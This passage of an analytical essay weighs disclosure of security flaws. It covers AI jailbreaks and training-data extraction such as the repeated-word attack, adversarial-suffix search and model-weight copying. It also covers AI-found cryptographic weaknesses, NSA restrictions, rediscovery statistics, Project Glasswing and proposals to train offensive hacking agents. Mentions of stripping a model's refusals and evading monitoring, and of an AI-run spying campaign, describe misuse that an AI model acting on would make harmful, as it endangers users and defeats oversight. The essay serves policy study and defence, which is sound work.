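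A fixed delay can still work when a repair is slow. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands told the chip maker NXP and the Dutch government that they had broken the cipher in the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transport and entry cards worldwide. NXP couldn't repair cards already in use, but the researchers planned to wait until October to publish, which gave operators seven months to add other protections or begin replacing the cards. NXP sued to stop them. In July a Dutch court refused to block publication, citing freedom of expression, and held that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from describing it.

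American researchers went longer without that kind of protection. In 2005 the network company Cisco sued Michael Lynn after he gave a talk about a flaw in its routers, even though Cisco had released a fix months before. He settled by agreeing not to discuss the subject further. In 2015 the US government granted a DMCA exemption for good-faith security research on many kinds of software, but it covers only bypassing a digital lock, not distributing tools that do so. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, but private companies can still sue.

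## What rules now govern publishing attacks on AI and by AI?

Researchers who attack AI models have mostly borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security. In late 2026, AI companies also had to decide how to handle attacks their own models had found on the encryption that protects the internet. They had no settled custom to follow, and the US government was much more involved in the decision.

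### Telling the company first

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered the repeated-word attack, which made ChatGPT output some of its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later, the deadline Project Zero sets for software companies. The paper includes the prompt and some of the output, but blacks out a real person's contact details in one example.

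Carlini and another group took more precautions in 2024, when they copied the last layer of two commercial language models. They got OpenAI's permission, kept one model's width secret, deleted the extracted weights, and warned every company they knew to be vulnerable, along with several that were not. They published in March, after OpenAI and Google had changed their services.

The 2024 attack suited coordinated disclosure better than the word-repetition attack, because it depended on features of the service that the companies could change without altering the model. OpenAI blocked requests to repeat a word, but the model still contained the memorized text. Nasr's team had warned that blocking one exploit would leave the underlying vulnerability in place. In January 2024 engineers at Dropbox, a file-storage company, found that ChatGPT still output training data when asked to repeat a phrase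 of several tokens instead of a single token.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Programmers can fix a buffer overflow by rewriting the faulty lines of code, but a jailbroken model has no such lines, and blocking one successful request may leave many others that work.

Delaying publication so that companies can prepare gives limited protection when anyone can generate new attacks. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which presented a program that searches for strings of text that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They told the companies beforehand so that they could block the strings printed in the paper, but anyone could run the program to find new ones.

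The same work showed how hard it can be to decide whom to tell about an attack. Zou's program used openly available models to find its strings, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. While a person who finds a flaw in one company's software can usually report it to that company, someone who finds a jailbreak may need to warn many developers, including some whose models they have never tried.

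Flaws in models with public weights are even harder to fix. The developer can release a better version but can't change copies people have already downloaded, just as Verance couldn't change the watermark on discs already sold. An attacker will keep the old version. Advance notice still helps businesses that run the model, since they can add a filter, but it doesn't stop people who downloaded the model to misuse it.

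The main benefit of publishing a jailbreak, unlike that of publishing a software flaw, is therefore that customers and regulators learn how far they can rely on the safeguards. Publication may not lead to a lasting repair.

### Permission to test

Many AI companies' terms of use forbid getting around safeguards, so a researcher who does so to find such flaws may lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, asked companies for a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research and a technical promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing it. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

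Longpre and a larger group, including software-security specialists and lawyers, made a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and state in a standard report which system has the flaw and how to reproduce it. Companies would set up programs to receive reports of many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and would protect the people who report them. A coordinating center would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, which would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

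These measures are still voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it authorizes good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it. Researchers who test the products of companies that haven't adopted it depend on the terms those companies set.

Bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws, often treat jailbreaks separately. OpenAI excluded them from the general bounty it opened in 2023. Google left them out of the AI bounty it launched in October 2025 and asked people to report them through its products instead. It said it handles harmful output by looking for trends across many reports, which doesn't fit well with paying individuals promptly.

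Companies pay for some jailbreaks but may require secrecy in return. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. The music industry had offered a similar trade in 2000, when Felten's team gave up the prize to keep its right to publish. Secrecy is easier to defend in OpenAI's case because the answers could be dangerous, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how the test went.

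Researchers have also sought legal protection, asking for an exemption from the DMCA to test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department supported the request, but the Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office found that the main obstacles were companies' terms of use and the threat of losing an account, which an exemption wouldn't remove. The government reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in October 2027.

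### Anthropic's lattice results

Anthropic handled the quantum algorithm its models had found for structured lattices much as a software researcher might. It shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026, two weeks before publishing them, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It also told the US government in advance, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

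The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of the 21 cryptographers who assessed the algorithm. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reported on 29 November that the group launched while people online were speculating that AI had made a breakthrough in codebreaking, although there was no public evidence of a practical break. The group offers to help researchers disclose an advance and notify the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026).

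CIRG published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. Because the mathematics was public, the group could give specific advice. It told organizations to choose the highest security level their systems can support, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also urged NIST to standardize more varied schemes, even if they are less efficient.

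Two weeks' notice was enough because the algorithm posed no practical threat. The HAWK attack in July had been equally safe to publish because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies did not think these posed an "immediate and widespread threat," but they didn't name the cryptography or describe the discoveries. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare."

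The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly supported a faster move. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too saw no immediate threat.

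On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic had already limited access to a model's hacking skills in April, through Project Glasswing, but withholding a scientific method departed further from the openness that had attracted Carlini to the company.

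The companies had a better reason for silence than the music industry did in 2001, because people can replace weak encryption if they have time, though they need much longer than 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule. Matishak and Martin report that a June presidential order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

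Switching to new encryption won't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Publishing a practical attack on the old encryption could therefore expose old secrets even after everyone had switched.

### The reported pause

The joint statement does not mention a pause in research. Reports of a pause come from journalists whose sources are anonymous or unidentified. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked for one, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes its account. Axios followed with *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), and Reuters with a report that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

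| | New York Times | Axios | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | people familiar with the matter | none identified | two people familiar with the matter |
| Companies asked to pause | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and apparently Google | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Timing | request made weeks before 3 December | private talks since the summer | Anthropic on hold since October, Google since November |
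| Did they pause? | no public confirmation | unclear whether all did | yes, all three |

The three reports agree that the government asked for a pause, but they may share sources, so they aren't necessarily independent evidence. They are less clear about how far the companies complied. Anthropic could have published its lattice results during a pause if it had finished the work earlier.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming a pause. He told a podcast that codebreaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters.

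The New York Times also reported that the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team working closely with the agency. According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering broader rules. These would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, give the NSA the first look at any important findings, and limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Compulsory rules would go well beyond the voluntary review that the NSA and universities agreed on in the early 1980s.

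### Careful disclosure or slower research?

Goldwasser supports part of what the government wants. In her article of 4 December, she welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thinks responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if defenders need time to understand and respond to it. But she argues against slowing down discovery itself. She says that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attack, and that nobody can expect to keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. A pause would therefore leave defenders knowing less without stopping their adversaries from looking.

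By this standard, the companies' decision to withhold their methods is defensible, at least for a time, but a general pause is not. The 5 December statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the anonymous reports are right, the two companies quoted it while their own research was on hold.

VandeHei writes that the companies had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't cracked the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the work and use it to crack the encryption first. Careful disclosure can't fully address that worry, because a spy can steal a discovery that a company hasn't published. Not developing the attack in the first place would avoid the risk of theft.

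The strength of that argument depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. A pause also doesn't stop Chinese companies from finding the same weaknesses themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the policy would fail for this reason.

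The proposed rules could also exclude many of the people best able to do the research. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, many of whom might not qualify for a US clearance. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Reuters reports that the pause has frustrated cryptographers and AI researchers, but it attributes this to its two anonymous sources, so it is hard to judge how widespread the frustration is.

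### What silence costs outsiders

People tried to guess the withheld details, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the hidden discovery might be a non-quantum attack on the 256-bit elliptic curves that help secure much of the web. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, but he added that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do.

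These guesses may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA's guidance doesn't say anyone has broken the methods on its list, none of which the agency had approved for national security systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. But the episode shows why it is hard to give useful advice while keeping a weakness secret, since telling people which methods to replace also tells attackers which ones may be weak.

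Partial secrecy also makes it harder for people to judge how quickly to act. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. He said his firm had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. NIST's short statement on 3 December named no specific algorithms. It told organizations to speed up their move to new methods and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones.

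Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush the change and disrupt important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke out. Independent experts therefore can't check the official assurance that there is no immediate threat the way CIRG checked the lattice results.

Unlike the usual disclosure of a software flaw, the joint statement sets no date for publishing the methods, and the NSA may prefer a long delay because it also breaks foreign codes. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws its agencies discover, but Soghoian thinks this process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asks whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them to itself, which only people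 with access to classified information know. If it had, an earlier warning could have given everyone more time to replace the old encryption.

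## Does attack research help defenders more than attackers?

An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it. The odds depend on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per year that someone else independently finds a flaw its first finder already knows about. If this rate is r and the flaw would otherwise stay in use for t years, the chance that someone else finds it in that time is

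1 − (1 − r)^t

If other people have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that a researcher has found, the chance that one of them finds it within seven years is 52 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the seven-year chance is only 7 percent. A researcher who reports the flaw has a good chance of beating a criminal to it at the higher rate, but at the lower rate may mainly be telling criminals about something they would have missed.

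The answer also depends on how long a fix takes, how many users install it, and how much a published description helps attackers. Disclosure deadlines put pressure on software companies to release fixes, but they can't make anyone install them. Researchers have studied these quantities in ordinary software for more than 20 years, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

### Rescorla's case against routine disclosure

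In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared what happens when a researcher reports a flaw with what happens when he says nothing. If he reports it, attackers learn about it and break into machines whose owners haven't yet installed the fix. Call this damage C_pub. If he says nothing, there is no damage unless a criminal finds the flaw too. The criminal can then use it secretly for a while, causing extra damage C_priv, until someone notices and the flaw becomes public anyway. If p is the chance of this happening, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

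p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose p is 52 percent, publication would lead to 100 break-ins, and secret use would lead to 40. Silence would then lead to an average of 0.52 × (100 + 40), or about 73 break-ins, fewer than the 100 from publication. If automatic updates cut the 100 to 20, silence would lead to an average of 0.52 × (20 + 40), or about 31 break-ins, and publication to only 20, so the flaw would be worth reporting just because users install the fix faster.

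Rescorla had no direct measurements of p, so he looked at whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. The fewer flaws a program has, the more often two people will find the same one, and the more sharply reports should decline as the program ages. He took 1,391 flaws from a public database and measured each one's age from the release of the earliest version it affected. He found no significant decline in reports for four operating systems he examined separately. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

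Rescorla also considered the interpretation of the data most favorable to disclosure, in which people eventually find every flaw, half of them within roughly three years. Even then, staying silent delays the damage. If people value avoiding harm now 3 percent more than avoiding it a year later, disclosure is worthwhile only if the period of secret use adds at least 12 percent to the damage. Rescorla doubted that it would, because heavy use of a flaw attracts attention. He cited an estimate that secret flaws leak out after about a month.

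Readers of a cryptography mailing list challenged Rescorla that June. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, people very often find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ariel Waissbein, whom Rescorla quoted, thought that the real benefit comes later, when researchers build a theory around their mistakes and find general solutions. Rescorla partly allows for this in his paper, where he argues only against routinely publishing flaws of a known type and accepts that research into new types may well be worthwhile. His argument therefore does not apply to differential cryptanalysis, but it may apply to yet another jailbreak that works by rewording a request.

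### Evidence that the supply can shrink

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and checked old versions of the source code to find when each had entered. Of these, 87 were already present when that period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

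The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws that they eventually reported. According to a statistical model, they had found an estimated 67.6 percent of all the old flaws by 2005, which would leave about 42 in the code.

Ozment and Schechter suspected that Rescorla's database had misled him, because it often failed to list older versions that a flaw affected. But Rescorla had noticed this problem and argued that it should make the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster, not slower. The choice of software may matter more, since OpenBSD's developers had worked unusually hard at removing flaws. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so OpenBSD reports may have fallen partly because researchers had lost interest in old code. Later work by Shi, Zou and colleagues supports Ozment and Schechter. Their paper, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s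 Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A shrinking supply of flaws is only indirect evidence about rediscovery. In his doctoral dissertation, Ozment found strong anecdotal evidence that people working separately find the same flaws. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens.

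For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had rare access to the records of a private group that found flaws and wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for zero-days, flaws with no publicly available fix. According to Ablon's slides on the study, at the end of each year they counted the share of the group's stockpile that others had found and published, discarded those flaws, and started again with the rest. The median share was 5.76 percent a year. Checking every 90 days instead gave a median of 0.87 percent.

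They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public. That is much shorter than the yearly figure implies, since a constant risk of 5.76 percent a year would give an average life of about 17 years. The mismatch is probably partly because the yearly shares varied widely, which makes their median a poor guide to the long run. An executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, thought 6.9 years was far too long and put the average closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

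In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of Firefox, Google's Chrome browser, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. In 340 cases, or 12.7 percent, a second person or team had independently reported the same flaw. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android.

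| Flaws | Found again soon | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile | 0.87% in 90 days | 5.76% |
| Chrome | 6.9% in a month | 10.2% |
| Android | 13.9% in a month | 21.9% |

The studies reached different results mainly because they looked at different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws in popular products that many people were searching, often for the same rewards and with the same tools. RAND's group chose flaws it hoped would stay secret, and probably found many of them by studying the code by hand, which tends to find different flaws than automated testing does.

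Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it came before the fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. Incomplete records also hid some rediscoveries. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The RAND study counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about rediscovery by other spies, who would tell nobody.

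The figures are still good enough to show that an agency can't assume the flaws it keeps secret will stay undiscovered, and that researchers can't assume criminals already know about every flaw they report. RAND's yearly rate gives a 34 percent chance of rediscovery over seven years.

### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec measured the other part of Rescorla's calculation, the attacks that use a flaw before anyone publishes it. They searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files used in such attacks. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication, including 11 whose early use was previously unknown. These attacks had gone on for ten months on average before publication, longer than the one month Rescorla had assumed. After publication, the number of attacks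 using a flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

These results weaken the case for both secrecy and publication. Criminals can use a flaw for most of a year without being noticed, but many more people use it once it is public. Counting attacks favors secrecy, because it gives the same weight to a spy stealing a government's files as to a common virus infecting a home computer. Bilge and Dumitraș could see only attacks that antivirus companies eventually recognized, so they probably missed the most careful spies.

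More recent figures suggest that slow updating is a large part of the problem. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a report by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. According to the report, attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public, and the flaw gradually becomes less useful as more people update their systems. Attackers had first used most of 2023's top exploited flaws before a fix was available, up from less than half the year before, so researchers reported those flaws too late to prevent the first attacks.

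### What happens when both sides spend more

AI may soon let both attackers and defenders search far more code than they can now. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered this kind of change in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), arguing that as both sides invest more, the balance may first shift toward the attacker and then back toward the defender.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find a share d. If defenders fix everything they find and a share u of users install the fixes, the number of flaws that attackers can use against a typical machine is

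100 × a × (1 − d × u)

When both sides search equally hard, a and d are the same. The result then depends heavily on how many users install the fixes:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When both sides invest little in searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching gives attackers more to use. When both invest heavily, they find nearly all the flaws, and defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find. But this protects users only if they install the fixes. If half of them don't, more searching by both sides helps attackers at every level of investment.

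The model also assumes that the number of flaws is limited. The OpenBSD results suggest this can be true of old code, but developers keep adding new code with new flaws. A company could benefit from searching each new version for flaws before release, when attackers don't yet have a copy.

### Why AI differs from ordinary software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that openness would work for them as it had for software security. They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether an effective countermeasure can spread quickly. Software flaws can often be fixed quickly after publication, because the company can write a patch and send it to every user. Much AI misuse exploits people or institutions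 rather than software. If someone publishes a better way to imitate voices, for instance, nobody can send out a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general. Attacks on AI models are more like software flaws, but most of the defenses that Carlini and his colleagues broke had no good fix. Publishing those attacks probably did little harm, since real attackers seldom needed tiny pixel changes. Publishing is harder to justify for a jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a widely used chatbot, because an attacker can benefit at once.

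How much publication helps in such a case depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can add a filter and protect every copy the same day, so in the table's terms, everyone installs the fix. The company also doesn't have to reveal what it changed. Rescorla conceded in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile after all if companies could fix them without disclosing them. He doubted that this would work for ordinary software, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. They can't do that with a filter on someone else's server, although they can still probe it with requests. So a private report about a hosted model usually helps defenders.

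A company can also withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable went offline during a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote at the time that he wasn't optimistic about getting it back soon.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and the person who would have to install a safer version is often the attacker. Attack research on such models therefore helps defenders most before release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or withhold the weights.

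Nobody seems to have measured the rediscovery rate for attacks on AI models or for flaws that AI finds. Two events from 2026 suggest that it could be high. A human researcher came close to Claude's attack on HAWK within the same week, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that led to the December restrictions. Herr and colleagues noted that rediscovery often happens because people use similar tools. If thousands of people give the same few models the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Flaws would then stay secret for less time, which would strengthen the case for reporting them quickly.

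### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through a program called Project Glasswing. It gave a restricted group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public, so that they could look for flaws in their own software and in software that many others rely on. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. A few days earlier, he had quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who predicted that much high-impact research on software flaws would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days".

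At the launch, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, so it was there during most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and no one had noticed it in the two decades since. This supports their conclusion that many old flaws were still undiscovered in 2005, though it doesn't confirm their estimate of a third.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic said that fewer than 1 percent of the flaws it had found by then had been fully fixed. Mozilla showed that a well-staffed team could move faster when, later that month, it fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of its Firefox browser. For comparison, a sample that Herr and colleagues took from five years of Firefox releases had 472 serious flaws, though the two counts follow different rules. Many of the world's most widely used programs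 depend on a few volunteers, who can't work at that pace. For them, a long list of flaws may be a burden until someone helps with the repairs.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Large totals of flaws found, such as Mozilla's, don't prove that it has one, because an older model might have found many of the same flaws with as much time and money.

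The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one, although an exploit helps prove that the flaw is real. In the RAND study, the median time to write an exploit was 22 days after finding the flaw. If a model that is mainly better at exploiting flaws cuts this to hours, slow updates become more dangerous, because anyone who reads about a new fix may be able to attack the machines that don't have it yet.

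Epoch's estimate also suggests that the head start might last about seven months, because other developers would have reached the same level by about November 2026 if they had kept to the trend. That is long enough for Mozilla to fix its browser and for most Firefox users to update, but much shorter than the two years in which attackers keep profiting from published flaws elsewhere. Glasswing probably helped the organizations that could act quickly, but its benefit to everyone else depends on how many fixes reached them in time.

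### Should defenders build AI attackers?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) want defenders to go further. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, they argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most computer users until now. Attackers have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable targets and crude attacks on many. An AI agent can make careful attacks on thousands of small targets, and few need to succeed for the attacker to profit. For example, if each attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, the attacker profits when a success is worth more than $1,000. If a person did the work for $100 an attempt, with the same success rate, each success would have to bring in more than $100,000.

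Zhuo and colleagues don't expect developers' safeguards to prevent this. An attacker who has a model's weights can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, turn off its filters and avoid any monitoring. Leaving examples of attacks out of the training data doesn't help much either, because a model that is good at programming can work out new attacks for itself. They conclude that defenders should train offensive agents first, to learn which flaws attackers are likely to exploit and how.

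Developers would keep these agents in isolated copies of real computer networks and record everything the agents do. The copies are also useful for training because it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. Developers would test each version and restrict the more capable ones more tightly. They would then use the records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release these defensive agents to the public.

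This plan automates what cryptanalysts have always done, but a thief can copy an AI agent and run thousands of copies, which no one can do with a trained cryptanalyst. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very hard to keep such agents out of criminals' hands, and that training models to refuse criminals may not be enough. Their distinction between offensive and defensive agents is also less clear than it sounds, because even an agent labelled defensive does part of an attacker's work when it finds a flaw and explains its cause.

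They consider two other objections. The first is that criminals may avoid AI agents because real attacks require stealth and reliability. They reply that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools that were cheap enough, and Anthropic had already reported a spying campaign run largely by AI in 2025. The second is that AI progress might stall before the worst risks appear. Mythos Preview and the attacks on HAWK and internet cryptography have made that objection much weaker since the paper came out in February 2026.

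A better objection is that defenders may already have more flaws than they can fix. Rescorla wanted to move some effort from finding flaws to installing fixes and recovering from attacks. Ablon and Bogart advised defenders to assume attackers will sometimes get in and to design systems that limit the damage.

Defenders still need some offensive AI to test whether these measures work, and Glasswing's partners already had a model that could find and exploit flaws. The case for training even stronger attackers depends on whether the same investment also speeds up repairs. Zhuo and colleagues do want agents that write and test patches, and such agents may help volunteers who maintain old software more than another list of flaws would.
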